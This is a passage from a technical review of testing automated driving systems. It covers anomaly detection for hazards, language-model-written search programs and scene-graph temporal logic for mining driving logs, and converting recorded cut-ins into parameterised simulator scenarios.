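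Common hazards are the more serious problem because the results omit them and nobody notices. For example, a driver might follow another car at 30 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, or half a second. Suppose Jiao and colleagues' model learned from a motorway where the median gap in this context is 40 metres. With a realistic spread (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of the gap), about 2.5% of drivers come closer than 15 metres. The intensity is 27, above the threshold of 17, so the model flags the driver. If the model instead learned from a motorway with a median gap of 20 metres and the same spread, 28% of drivers come closer than 15 metres. The intensity is then 2, so the model does not flag the same behaviour.

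The more common tailgating is, the less likely a method that learns from the traffic data is to flag it as unusual, even though the driver has just as little time to react if the car ahead brakes hard. A forecasting model has the same weakness, since a car that steadily follows another at half a second is easy to predict. Evasive acceleration also misses the tailgater, because two cars at the same speed are not on a collision course and the value is zero. A simple rule on time headway finds the tailgater immediately.

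Whether an unusual event is dangerous also depends on who is driving. *PRISMA* (2023) derives risk measures by simulating many possible continuations of a recorded situation, and a model of an ADS, instead of a human driver, can control the simulated ego vehicle. The resulting measure estimates the risk with that system in control, which is closer to what a test engineer needs than a measure of how rarely human drivers get into the situation.

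### Hazards nobody had listed

None of these studies directly tested whether its method finds hazards that experts had missed. Weber and colleagues measured how well the clusters reproduced an existing list. Sonntag and colleagues came closest, since developers recognised at least one real edge case among the outliers. However, Sonntag and colleagues asked whether the videos were unusual, not whether the developers' own catalogues already contained them. Stopping on the emergency lane after crossing several lanes is rare, but an expert could have thought of it. Lyu and colleagues grouped their anomalies into unstable following, sudden acceleration or braking, mild sideways drift and abrupt sideways manoeuvres, all of which are familiar to traffic engineers. The methods do provide recorded examples of rare events, including some that a TTC rule misses.

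A fairer test would remove one known type of hazard from the rules and labels and check whether the software still ranks recorded examples of that hazard near the top. GSSM's predecessor was trained without labelled near-crashes, so its test on the 100-Car near-crashes comes close to this, but most of those were rear-end conflicts that a formula found just as well.

Clustering, autoencoders and forecasting are also limited to finding what is unusual in their input, which in the studies above was mostly positions, speeds and lane markings. For example, a drone dataset that tracks only road users would not include a mattress that slid off a roof rack. A forecasting model could still flag the drivers who swerve around it, but a reviewer would need the video to see why they swerved.

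## Searching driving logs with written descriptions

Anomaly scores flag whatever is rare in the data. An engineer who wants every case of one situation, such as a car cutting in ahead of the test vehicle, needs a search. The engineer can search by tags, but someone has to write each combination of tags by hand. Since 2025, researchers have used language models to write the search program from a one-sentence description.

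### From a sentence to a program

Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, call their version of this method RefProg. Tracking software first finds the road users in the camera and laser-scanner data and follows each one over time. The language model then receives the engineer's sentence, a list of 28 small functions with explanations, and some example programs. Some functions take a set of tracked objects and return the ones that meet a condition, such as turning, accelerating or being near a pedestrian, and the times when they meet it. Others combine results with "and", "or" and "not".

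For "a car cuts in ahead of the test vehicle", the model could write a program with these steps:

1. Take all cars, with the times at which each is in view.
2. Find the times at which each car is changing lanes.
3. Find the times at which each car is in the ego vehicle's lane.
4. Find the times at which each car is ahead of the ego vehicle and within 30 metres.
5. Return the cars and times that appear in the results of steps 2, 3 and 4.

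Suppose car 17 changes lanes between 6 and 10 seconds into a log, enters the ego vehicle's lane at 8 seconds, and stays 25 metres ahead of the ego vehicle throughout. The program returns car 17 from 8 to 10 seconds, leaving out the first half of the lane change, when the car was still in its old lane.

If the lane-change function marks the whole manoeuvre, the program returns cars leaving the ego vehicle's lane as well as cars cutting in. Car 23, for example, starts ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane and moves out of it. Until it crosses the lane marking, it is changing lanes while still ahead of the ego vehicle and in its lane, so it meets every condition. The program runs without an error message, so the engineer discovers the mistake only by watching the clips.

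### The RefAV benchmark

*RefAV* is also a benchmark for such searches. It pairs 1,000 logs from the Argoverse 2 Sensor Dataset with written queries, making 10,000 pairs in total. Each log lasts about 15 seconds, and human annotators have labelled the tracks of 30 kinds of object in the logs. For each pair, Argoverse's *AV2 2025 Scenario Mining Challenge Announcement* requires software to determine whether the situation described occurs in the log, find its start and end, and track the objects involved.

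For most of the queries, Davidson and colleagues had a language model combine the functions into programs and then describe each program in words. They ran the programs on the annotated tracks. In the final version of the paper, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2026) report that this worked about 70% of the time. Annotators spent 200 hours watching the results and correcting the programs. The team then sampled about 8,000 pairs in which the described situation occurs and 2,000 in which it does not.

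The contest ranks entries by HOTA-Temporal, a version of the tracking score HOTA (higher-order tracking accuracy) that counts an object only while the description applies to it. For one query,

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA),

averaged over 19 limits on how far a reported position may be from the true one. DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct, false and missed detections. AssA measures in a similar way how consistently the software follows the same object.

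Suppose a cut-in lasts four seconds and the scorer checks two moments per second, eight in all. The program returns the right car from one second after the cut-in starts until one second after it ends. That gives six correct detections, two false ones and two misses, so DetA is 6/10. AssA and the score are also 0.6. If the tracking software gives the car a new identity number a second and a half after the program starts returning it, AssA drops to about 0.34 and the score to 0.45, although the program returned the same car at the same times.

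Timestamp balanced accuracy measures only whether the software picked the right moments. It averages the share of moments with the situation that the software flagged and the share of moments without it that the software left unflagged. In the example, the software flagged 6 of the 8 moments with the cut-in and left 20 of the other 22 unflagged, so it scores 83%. The new identity number doesn't affect this score. Software that flagged every moment, or none, would score 50%.

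The table shows results from the 2026 version of the paper. "Computed" tracks come from tracking software and "annotated" ones from the human labels.

| Method | Tracks | HOTA-Temporal | Timestamp balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return every object | annotated | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Return every object of the class in the query | computed | 19.2 | 55.0 |
| Compare a caption of each object with the query | computed | 20.2 | 57.1 |
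| Give GPT-5 the tracks and the map | computed | 37.2 | 62.3 |
| RefProg | computed | 50.1 | 74.6 |
| Winner of the 2025 contest | computed | 53.4 | 76.6 |
| RefProg | annotated | 64.8 | 80.7 |

Each caption describes an object at a single moment, including its position and speed, so it cannot show how a manoeuvre develops. GPT-5 wrote analysis code from scratch, and the ready-made functions added another 13 points.

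RefProg scored 65 out of 100 with annotated tracks and about 15 points lower with computed ones. By the 2025 count, 9,880 of the 10,000 queries came from programs built with the same functions RefProg uses, so a correct program exists for almost every query, but the model often fails to find it. An engineer's own query may have no correct program, so the benchmark probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. However, RefProg also did slightly better than trained systems on nuPrompt, whose queries were not built from these functions.

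### The 2026 entries

*SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) adds a filter before the program runs and another after it. The first uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into numbers that can be compared, to match the query against three-second windows of video. Only the tracks in the five best-matching windows go on to the next stage. When the language model writes the program, it also receives the ten most similar queries from a collection of verified programs. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts. Finally, a small trained network compares each returned track with the query and removes poor matches.

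On the validation logs, the video filter raised HOTA-Temporal from 40.2 to 48.3, the examples raised it to 51.3, and the final network raised it to 53.1. The filter averages the images in each window and so ignores their order. It can recognise a bus or rain, but it cannot distinguish a car entering the lane from one leaving it.

The method also cut computing time from about 43 to 24 seconds per query and log with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every log took that long, one query over one hour of driving would still need 1.6 hours on a graphics card. Logs can be processed in parallel, but at that rate it would be impractical to search millions of hours of driving for each new description.

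AutoMine, a system from the car maker Xiaomi and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, adds more checks. As Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, it first repairs the tracks by reconnecting fragments that probably belong to the same object. The team rewrote the functions to use evidence from several frames instead of one, and added others that ask a vision-language model questions about the images. After a program runs on real logs, the software summarises the output, including the object types and the share of logs with no result, and the language model uses the summary to correct the program.

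On the validation logs, changing the functions helped most, raising HOTA-Temporal from 24.0 to 31.5. Repairing the tracks before that had added 1.9 points, and correcting the programs afterwards added 2.5. The summary shows when a program finds nothing or returns pedestrians for a query about cars. It would help less with the faulty cut-in program, because the cars that program returns and their positions are plausible.

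HYU_OASIS won the 2026 contest. AutoMine had the best timestamp balanced accuracy but came third on HOTA-Temporal. The table shows some of the test results from *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026).

| Rank | Entry | HOTA-Temporal | Timestamp balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HYU_OASIS | 38.50 | 74.32 |
| 2 | MTL (Argonaut) | 37.04 | 75.50 |
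| 3 | AutoMine | 36.38 | 77.21 |
| 11 | Deng and colleagues | 27.91 | 69.65 |
| 12 | RefProg (baseline) | 26.27 | 68.07 |
| 13 | SM-Agent (baseline) | 23.25 | 66.95 |

These scores are not comparable with the 2025 ones, probably because the queries or the scoring changed. RefProg scored 50.1 in the paper and 26.3 here, and SM-Agent, which won in 2025 with 53.4, now scores below RefProg. SMc2f's 53.1 therefore does not show that it is better than AutoMine.

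A timestamp score of 77% could also mean many false alarms in ordinary driving. Elspas and colleagues found that cut-ins took up 0.7% of the time. At that share, if the software flags 77% of the moments in a cut-in and wrongly flags 23% of the others, only about 2% of the flagged moments would belong to a cut-in.

### Programs that run but find the wrong thing

Crashes are the easiest faults to detect, but crash rates are a poor measure of whether programs are correct. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, 0.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs crashed, compared with 2.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the newer model's programs scored higher (50.1 against 46.1).

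Many wrong programs reverse a relation. A function that looks for vehicles with a pedestrian nearby returns the vehicles, so a query about the pedestrians needs an extra step that swaps the two. Both Cao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues list reversed relations and unsuitable thresholds among the recurring errors. Other programs leave out a condition that a person would take for granted. For "car following a bicyclist", a model wrote a program that required a moving car behind a moving bicycle in the same lane, but it also returned cases in which the two were travelling in opposite directions.

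Small changes in the wording of a query can change the program that a language model writes for it. AutoMine has the model rephrase each query before writing code, but does not allow it to swap "passing" for "overtaking" or "stopped" for "parked". The second distinction matters because the function for stationary objects is meant to find parked vehicles, and returns only objects that moved less than two metres while in view. It therefore misses a car that stops for five seconds at a junction, but returns one that waits at a red light for an entire 15-second log.

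Some descriptions are too vague to have a single correct program. "Cuts in ahead" gives no distance, but the program needs one, and the 30 metres in the example above could just as well have been 15 or 50. The model chooses the threshold, and the engineer may never see it.

Causal relations are harder still to search for. *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (Chen and Greer, 2025) describes a program that looks for a truck changing lanes and then for a nearby car braking hard within a short time. This is a reasonable substitute for "the truck made the car brake", but it also returns a car that braked for a traffic light. The queries in NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* (2026), which closed to entries on 20 November, include causal relations.

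### Scene graphs and temporal logic

Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, separate the unreliable steps from the search. Their software turns each video frame into a scene graph, in which points represent objects and connections represent relations such as "near" or "in the same lane". A multimodal model adds the weather, the road surface and whether a school bus has its stop sign extended. The software builds the graphs once and stores them.

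An engineer then writes the scenario in linear temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. A cut-in from the right has three phases:

- φ₁: the other vehicle is in the lane to the right, within a distance *d* and heading the same way, and the ego vehicle is moving.
- φ₂: the other vehicle is in the ego vehicle's lane, ahead and to the side.
- φ₃: the other vehicle is in the ego vehicle's lane, directly ahead and within *d*.

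The whole scenario is

φ₁ ∧ (φ₁ U (φ₂ ∧ (φ₂ U (φ₃ ∧ F ¬φ₃)))),

where ∧ means "and", ¬ "not", U "until" and F "at some later moment". The formula requires the phases to follow one another and the last one to end. Car 23, which leaves the lane, goes through them in the opposite order and does not match. RefAV's functions for "and", "or" and "not" have no such notion of order, although a language model can write extra code that compares times.

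The same formula and graphs always give the same result. When a result is wrong, the engineer can check which conditions were true in each frame to find out whether the error is in the graph or the formula. Engineers can also inspect RefProg's code, but the model may write a different program the next time it is given the same sentence.

A formula can still fail to capture the event it was written for. Ramdhan and colleagues start from the sentence "aggressively cuts into the ego vehicle's lane, resulting in a near collision", but their formula contains only a distance, so a faster car that moves in close ahead and then pulls away satisfies it. Read literally, the formula also excludes a cut-in if the other car is still close ahead when the log ends. Writing formulas takes expert knowledge and many attempts, so Ramdhan and colleagues suggest that language models could draft them.

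They tested the method on 850 Argoverse 2 logs. Using scene graphs from the front camera alone, the search found 28% of the 64 cut-ins from the right, and 39% of its results were correct. When they added lanes from the map and positions and speeds from the annotated tracks, recall rose to 78% and precision to 94%. These figures measure agreement with a set of rules that used the same definition of a cut-in to produce the reference list. The team checked a sample of that list by hand.

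### Broken tracks and missing visual cues

Most of the remaining errors in the scene-graph tests came from tracking. The software split 34% of the annotated tracks into two or more pieces, and the longest piece covered on average only 64% of the time an object was in view. If a car gets a new identity number halfway through a cut-in, neither piece of its track covers all three phases, so the search misses the event. In searches for following within 30 metres, the F1 score was 0.61 when the software had to identify the right vehicle and 0.80 when only the time had to match.

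These losses may be worst in the events that matter most for testing. Vehicles hide one another in dense traffic, and a car that appears from behind a truck at the last moment has only a short track. RefProg also discards objects that appear in only one frame, which removes noise but could also remove a child who is briefly visible between parked cars.

Other hazards are missing from the object lists. RefProg has no function for weather or lighting, so queries about them fail. AutoMine fills part of this gap with functions for traffic lights, road surface, occlusion and attached objects such as cargo. But each visual function introduces errors from the model it uses. In Ramdhan and colleagues' test, the multimodal model found the extended stop sign in all seven clips that showed one, but wrongly reported one in seven other logs. It had trouble with signs that were visible but folded in. Deng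 and colleagues used a vision-language model as a final check and discarded a result if the model did not see the event, which also removes correct results when the model misses the event.

### Waymo's rules and multimodal models

Waymo used rules and multimodal models to collect rare driving situations for a public dataset, and had people check the results. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, foreign objects on the road, special vehicles, "spotlight" and others. For most categories, Waymo used rules to search labels its software had already produced for objects, tracks, maps and predicted movements. These rules cover events such as cyclists losing control and vehicles cutting in aggressively. For the spotlight category, Waymo had Google's Gemini model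 search the database for particular rare objects.

In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. A precision of 30% is good for such a search. It is almost three times the share of crashes and near-crashes among SHRP 2's hard-braking hits, although Waymo's definition of a rare situation covers much more than crashes and near-crashes.

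Xu and colleagues treat 0.03% as the frequency of such situations in daily driving. But nobody reviewed the 99.9% of miles that the search discarded, so the true frequency could be higher. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds. Some were recorded by cars that were driving themselves, so unlike recordings of human drivers, they can show situations that were difficult for an ADS.

### What nobody thought to describe

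Every search in this section starts from a description, whether a sentence, a formula or a category. Gemini could look for rare objects in Waymo's database only after someone had chosen which ones. Davidson and colleagues ran into the same limit while building their benchmark. They watched all the validation and test videos for interesting behaviour that combinations of their functions could not easily capture, which was feasible because the 300 logs add up to about 75 minutes. The 2025 count includes 120 queries written by hand.

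In larger collections, anomaly detection can suggest which events to describe. In the exiD recordings, it flagged the truck that returned from an exit lane to the motorway, without a query. An engineer can then use a sentence or formula to find other trucks that did the same, whether or not anyone was in danger.

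## Turning a recorded event into a parameterised scenario

A search returns a clip with a few seconds of recorded positions and speeds for two road users. To test an ADS, engineers need a scenario file that a simulator can run, with values they can vary and the ADS in place of the recorded driver. Converting the clip into that scenario takes a series of decisions, each of which can make the test easier or harder than the original event.

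In the cut-in from the earlier sections, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s in the left lane of a two-lane motorway. A car travelling at 25 m/s in the right lane takes four seconds to move into the left lane. It crosses the lane marking halfway through, 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle.

### The ego vehicle and the challenger

In a recording from an instrumented car, that car is the ego vehicle. In drone video, any vehicle can be the ego vehicle, and the choice determines the scenario. When a car moves from the right lane to the left, the event is a cut-in for the driver in the left lane and a cut-out for a driver who was following the car in the right lane. A cut-out can reveal a slower vehicle ahead.

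De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, treated every vehicle in the highD drone recordings as the ego vehicle once, which gave 109,986 recordings. They ended each recording when the ego vehicle was 100 metres from its last recorded position, because vehicles ahead would otherwise vanish as they left the drone's view. This discards almost a quarter of the 420 metres of road that the camera covers.

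To find the challenger, the engineer assumes that the ego vehicle keeps its speed and course and looks for what it would hit. In the example, the ego vehicle would hit the other car four seconds after that car crosses the marking. The engineer leaves out a third car, 80 metres ahead at 30 m/s, because it plays no part. The challenger need not be at fault, and it can be an object such as a heavy piece of cargo on the road.

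### The challenger framework

Engineers in PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated motorway driving, built a catalogue of scenario types. They classify an event by the side of the ego vehicle that the challenger would hit (front, rear or side) and by the challenger's starting position. There are eight possible starting positions around the ego vehicle, but many lead to the same type. A car that starts behind the ego vehicle and ends up in front of it has to pass alongside first, so they group it with cars that start alongside.

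Front collisions therefore come in three types:

| Challenger's position at the start | Example |
|---|---|
| Ahead, in the ego vehicle's path | The car in front brakes |
| Ahead, to one side of that path | A slower car cuts in |
| Alongside | A car overtakes and pulls in too close |

The cut-in in the example belongs to the second type. Engineers can match these types to the crash types in American accident statistics to look up how frequent and severe such crashes are. A crash type alone is not enough for a test because it describes the collision but leaves out much of the movement before it.

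Other road users can make the event harder or easier without being on a collision course with the ego vehicle. The framework gives them three roles:

- An **action constraint** blocks a way out. If a truck is driving in the right lane beside the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle cannot swerve into the space that the other car has left. Engineers can describe a row of vehicles with a gap in it by the size and position of the gap, which takes fewer parameters than describing each vehicle.
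- A **dynamic occlusion** hides the challenger for part of the event, as when a van pulls away and reveals a slow car. Engineers check for it by drawing lines from the ego vehicle to the challenger's outline. They ignore the type of sensor, although a radar may detect a hidden car through reflections.
- A **causal chain** explains the challenger's behaviour. If a truck brakes in the right lane, the car behind it may move left to avoid it. This can make the scenario easier, because a system that notices the truck braking can anticipate the cut-in.

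The framework leaves out single-vehicle crashes, such as skidding or driving off the road, because they have no challenger. This is a large gap for data such as SHRP 2, where many of the crashes were tyre strikes. The framework also assumes that the ego vehicle drives straight at constant speed among traffic going the same way, so intersections and conflicts caused by the ego vehicle's own lane change need further types. It does not specify how to describe the timing when two challengers act at once. Slippery roads and low sun are not challengers, so engineers have to notice them and add them separately.

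### Scenario types in city traffic

At intersections, paths cross and merge in many more ways. King, Braun and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing the Variety of Urban Logical Scenarios from Bird-view Trajectories*, classified scenarios by their sequence of manoeuvres. They analysed about 750 vehicles at an American intersection without traffic lights. A driver who turns left across traffic and then turns right produces three scenarios, one for each turn and one for both together.

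The software found 1,172 concrete scenarios and grouped those with identical sequences into 504 logical scenarios. Of these, 91% had three examples or fewer, far too few to set a parameter range. The largest group, with 113 examples, was vehicles driving straight across without meeting anyone. Brief changes in the ego vehicle's motion, such as accelerating or standing still, added more logical scenarios than anything else. These changes describe the recorded driver, whom the ADS will replace, so many of the 504 logical scenarios probably differ in ways that do not matter for a test.

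*scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) avoids some of this fragmentation by using smaller units. It divides each drive into stretches, such as one intersection, and then into base scenarios, which each describe the relation between the ego vehicle and one other road user, such as "following a vehicle from the same arm of the intersection". The software found 59,253 base scenarios in the inD drone recordings. The team checked 150 at random and found no errors, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to 2%, or about 1,200 wrong scenarios. Engineers can combine the units into sequences and search for them, and can pool the parameters of the same unit across intersections.

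Most organisations have built a database for their own region, in their own format. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a common interface from the EU project SUNRISE that lets a user query several databases at once. SUNRISE finished in August 2025. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, also lists a project called SYNERGIES that is to link databases including StreetWise and Safety Pool. A shared interface makes scenarios easier to find, but the same event may still start and end at different moments in two databases, or be described by different parameters.

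### Start, end and trigger

Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic lane change scenario extraction and generation of scenarios in OpenX format*, built a pipeline that automatically turns laser-scanner recordings from a test car (the ego vehicle) into simulator files. The software locates lane markings from the bright reflection of road paint and joins them into lanes. Once a second, it checks each vehicle's lane and its sideways distance from the ego vehicle's path. It follows any vehicle that is in another lane, ahead of or beside the ego vehicle, and more than 1.5 metres from the path. If that vehicle enters the ego vehicle's lane and comes within 0.5 metres of the path, the software records a cut-in. For a cut-out, the two conditions are reversed.

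The team had found 12 cut-ins and 6 cut-outs in the data by hand. The software found all 18 and reported two cut-ins that had not happened. In both false reports, a vehicle that had been waiting at a junction joined the ego vehicle's lane. The result shows that the rules work on this road, but with so few events it is weak evidence of recall elsewhere.

The software starts each scenario eight seconds before the lane change, to give the ADS time to start up in the simulator, and ends it five seconds after. *The ConScenD Dataset* converted highD recordings for UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. It instead measures the parameters when the other car starts to move sideways, then adds five seconds of driving at constant speed before that moment.

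In the example, the ego vehicle gains 5 metres on the other car every second. The gap is 20 metres when the other car reaches the lane marking, so it was 30 metres when the lane change began two seconds earlier, and 55 metres five seconds before that. The simulation starts with the cars 55 metres apart, and the other car begins its lane change when the gap shrinks to 30 metres.

Adding constant-speed driving helps with drone data, because vehicles leave highD's view so soon that few of the recorded cut-ins would fill a window of eight seconds before and five after. *The ConScenD Dataset* still discards every lane change that does not both start and finish in view, partly to exclude those that drivers abandoned or made twice. These would distort the statistics for ordinary cut-ins, but an ADS should also be tested on a car that starts to move over and then pulls back.

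If distance triggers the lane change, the ADS can delay or prevent the cut-in by slowing down. If it slows from 30 to 27 m/s at the start, it closes in at only 2 m/s, and the gap takes 12.5 seconds to shrink from 55 to 30 metres. If it slows to 25 m/s, the cut-in never happens, and the ADS may still pass the test. An engineer could trigger the lane change by time instead, but a cautious ADS would then have a larger gap at the cut-in than the recorded driver had.

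### Removing the recorded driver's reaction

The ADS has to react for itself, so the scenario must not contain the recorded driver's braking. For the ego vehicle, a follow-up study, *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022), kept only the starting speed and lane. *The ConScenD Dataset* leaves a placeholder in each file where the tester connects the system that will drive.

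The recorded driver's braking is easy to delete, but the braking may already have changed the other values. Suppose the driver in the example sees the other car begin to drift and brakes at 1 m/s² during the two seconds before it crosses the marking. The ego vehicle then travels two metres less and slows to 28 m/s. When the other car reaches the marking, the gap is 22 metres instead of 20, the closing speed is 3 m/s instead of 5, and the required deceleration is 0.2 m/s² instead of 0.63. If the software reads the values at that moment, the ADS gets an easier test because the recorded driver was alert. Reading the ego vehicle's speed and the gap when the sideways movement starts avoids this, unless the driver anticipated the cut-in even earlier.

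The ego driver may also have influenced other road users. The other car might have sped up because the ego driver flashed the headlights, and a car behind probably braked when the ego driver did. The conversion cannot remove these reactions, because the recording does not show how the others would have behaved without the ego driver's influence.

### How many numbers a lane change needs

The simplest useful version of the cut-in keeps the four parameters used earlier: the ego vehicle's speed *v*, the other car's speed *u*, the gap *d* at the marking and the duration *T* of the lane change. It assumes that the other car keeps its speed and moves sideways along a smooth, symmetrical curve. The gap at the start of the lane change is then

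*d*_start = *d* + (*v* − *u*) × *T* / 2

For the recorded event, this gives 20 + 5 × 2 = 30 metres.

Real drivers do not move so regularly. *The ConScenD Dataset* describes a cut-in with nine parameters, including the other car's final speed and its position within the lane, and models the sideways movement as a sine curve. When its files ran in esmini, a simple open-source player for such scenarios, the other car's sideways position was off by 0.40 metres on average. The simulated lane changes tended to be slightly gentler than the real ones, which makes the test a little too easy. In scenarios where the vehicle ahead braked, its change in speed was off by 4.49 km/h on average. The largest errors came from drivers who braked in steps.

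In the follow-up study, Karunakaran and colleagues described a cut-in with 18 parameters, including the other car's speed, distance travelled and elapsed time at the start and end of the lane change and at the end of the scenario. In the two recorded cut-ins they show, the simulated position along the road was off by 0.8 and 3.9 metres, compared with 5.0 and 5.7 metres with ConScenD's nine parameters. The sideways error in the first cut-in was about the same with either set. Two examples are not much evidence, but the reason for the improvement is clear, since a start and an end speed alone don't specify when the car changed speed in between.

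They also changed the other car's three later speeds to create new scenarios. To measure the danger, they used the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye:

*d*_min = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

ρ is the following driver's reaction time, *a* is the following vehicle's maximum acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking that can be expected of the following vehicle, and *B* is the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The original cut-in stayed close to the safe distance. Raising the three speeds by 2 or 4 m/s made the cut-in safer after the first two seconds. Lowering them by 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) put the cars closer than the safe distance, which turned a fairly safe scenario into a risky one. That change is not much larger than ConScenD's average speed error in the braking scenarios.

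Using more parameters reproduces a recorded event more accurately, but makes it harder to estimate how often each combination of values occurs and to cover the combinations in tests. *Video2Track* (2026) uses GPT-6 to extract the road layout, the manoeuvres and the order in which vehicles pass from a video, without measuring their trajectories. A generative model then produces new trajectories for a test track. These recreate the same kind of event, but their speeds and gaps come from the generative model, so they cannot show how the recorded drivers moved.

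### Writing the OpenSCENARIO file

An OpenSCENARIO file declares the parameters, lists the vehicles and refers to a separate description of the road, usually in a format called OpenDRIVE. The main part is the storyboard, which pairs conditions with actions. *Txt2Sce* (2025) gives an overview of these parts. For the cut-in, the storyboard would contain these steps:

1. Place the ego vehicle in the left lane at 30 m/s and connect the ADS.
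2. Place the other car in the right lane, 55 metres ahead, at 25 m/s.
3. When the gap reaches 30 metres, move the other car into the left lane over four seconds.
4. End the run five seconds after the lane change, or at a collision.

ConScenD used one such file, written by hand, for each logical scenario, and software filled in the values from highD. To stay near the regulation's limit of 60 km/h, ConScenD kept only scenarios in which the ego vehicle started at 70 km/h or less. Braking scenarios also had to include a deceleration of at least 2 m/s². This left 136 cut-ins and 38 braking scenarios. The hardest braking among the 38 was 3.3 m/s², but the regulation specifies a test at 6 m/s², so testers have to go beyond the recorded values to meet it.

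Two simulators can run the same scenario file differently, even when it uses a standard format. When the team moved its files from esmini to CARLA, a more detailed open-source simulator, they found that the two programs interpreted the numbering of neighbouring lanes in opposite ways. Without a correction, the other car would have moved away from the ego vehicle's lane. The version of CARLA they used also could not run the sine-shaped lane change, so they replaced it with a straight one. Schuldes and colleagues had similar trouble with tools that support only part of the standard. They also write that the standard needs more triggers for sideways movements at intersections.

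The road also has to be modelled. The ConScenD team drew roads from aerial photographs, while Karunakaran and colleagues generated them in 25-metre sections from the laser scans. With the second method, an error in a detected lane marking can affect both the road and the cut-in.

A newer form of the standard, OpenSCENARIO DSL, lets engineers state conditions such as "the other car ends up ahead in the same lane" without specifying every movement. A program then finds movements that meet the conditions. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) presents the first open-source tool that does this automatically, so far only for motorways. *OSC2Runner* (2026) runs such descriptions in CARLA and accounts for tyre grip. In one of its tests, a truck cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle and brakes suddenly. Engineers still need a source for the speeds and gaps, so the newer form changes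 how they write a scenario more than what they extract from the recording.

### Replaying the scenario

Before using a scenario file, engineers run it and compare the simulated path with the recorded one. Karunakaran and colleagues did this in their first study for cut-ins lasting about ten seconds. With ten samples of speed and distance, the simulated path closely matched the recording, but with five, both the path and the speeds drifted from it. This comparison checks the conversion only while the ego vehicle drives as it did in the recording.

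Because an ADS will drive differently from the recorded driver, Schuldes and colleagues offer three ways of exporting a scenario. The first replays every road user exactly as recorded, so if the ADS brakes where the recorded driver did not, the car behind keeps going and hits it. The second uses the recorded paths but lets a driver model change a vehicle's speed when a conflict arises. The third discards the recorded paths and generates movements from parameters.

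Plain replay often produces rear-end collisions. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded scenes in a simulator and had four driving systems drive through them. With replayed traffic, 39 to 47% of the runs ended in a collision. Of the collisions that were not the driving system's fault, 98% were rear-end. When the other vehicles could brake for the ego vehicle, such collisions fell from 195 to 9 in 656 runs. Replay also hid some collisions that the driving systems did cause, probably because a rear-end collision ended the run before the system made its mistake.

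Reactive traffic depends on how well the model of the other drivers works. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests models that learn to drive from recordings. All of them had far fewer collisions than plain replay when the ego vehicle departed from its recorded path. But the models that copied recorded driving most closely did not always react best, because they had learned how people respond to the recorded ego vehicle. An ADS that brakes earlier or later creates situations that were not in their training data.

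Replaying only the challenger is more defensible, because a driver who cuts in often has not noticed the ego vehicle. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses this method for crashes, with the automated vehicle taking over at a set moment while the other vehicle continues on its predetermined path. This works if the other driver did not react, but if that driver would have braked in response to the automated vehicle, the simulation overstates how severe the crash would have been.

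### How simplification changes the test result

Any parameterisation loses some of the recorded movement. De Gelder and Op den Camp checked whether this loss changes who passes the test. They simulated events from highD in two versions, one where the other vehicles followed their recorded movements and one where they followed a simplified description with a few parameters.

They used 362 cut-ins by slower cars at time headways below two seconds, 819 cut-outs, and 482 cases in which the vehicle ahead braked. The recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions, so simulating them unchanged would have produced no failures to compare. They therefore ran each event with ten starting headways, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 (gaps of 60 metres down to 6 at 30 m/s).

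Four models of a driver took the ego vehicle's place. The first two come from Regulation 157 and the other two from other research:

- The **Reg157** model brakes at 6 m/s², 0.35 seconds after the time to collision (TTC) falls below a limit that depends on speed.
- The **careful and competent driver** waits 0.6 seconds after the TTC falls below two seconds, then brakes with up to 7.59 m/s².
- The **RSS** model brakes as soon as the ego vehicle is too close both ahead and to the side.
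- The **fuzzy safety model** brakes early and gently when either of two risk measures rises above zero.

With the recorded movements, the number of collisions depended heavily on the model:

| Driver model | Cut-ins (3,620 runs) | Cut-outs (8,190 runs) | Vehicle ahead brakes (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reg157 | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Careful and competent driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
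| Fuzzy safety model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

The first two models do so badly behind a braking vehicle because they react only to the TTC, not to how hard the vehicle ahead is braking, and therefore start to brake too late.

De Gelder and Op den Camp then compared the two versions run by run, using three definitions of failure: a collision, a TTC below one second, and a need for braking close to the vehicle's limit. They treated failures with the recorded movements as the ground truth, so a simplification that misses failures lowers recall, and one that adds false failures lowers precision. They combined recall and precision in the F1 score.

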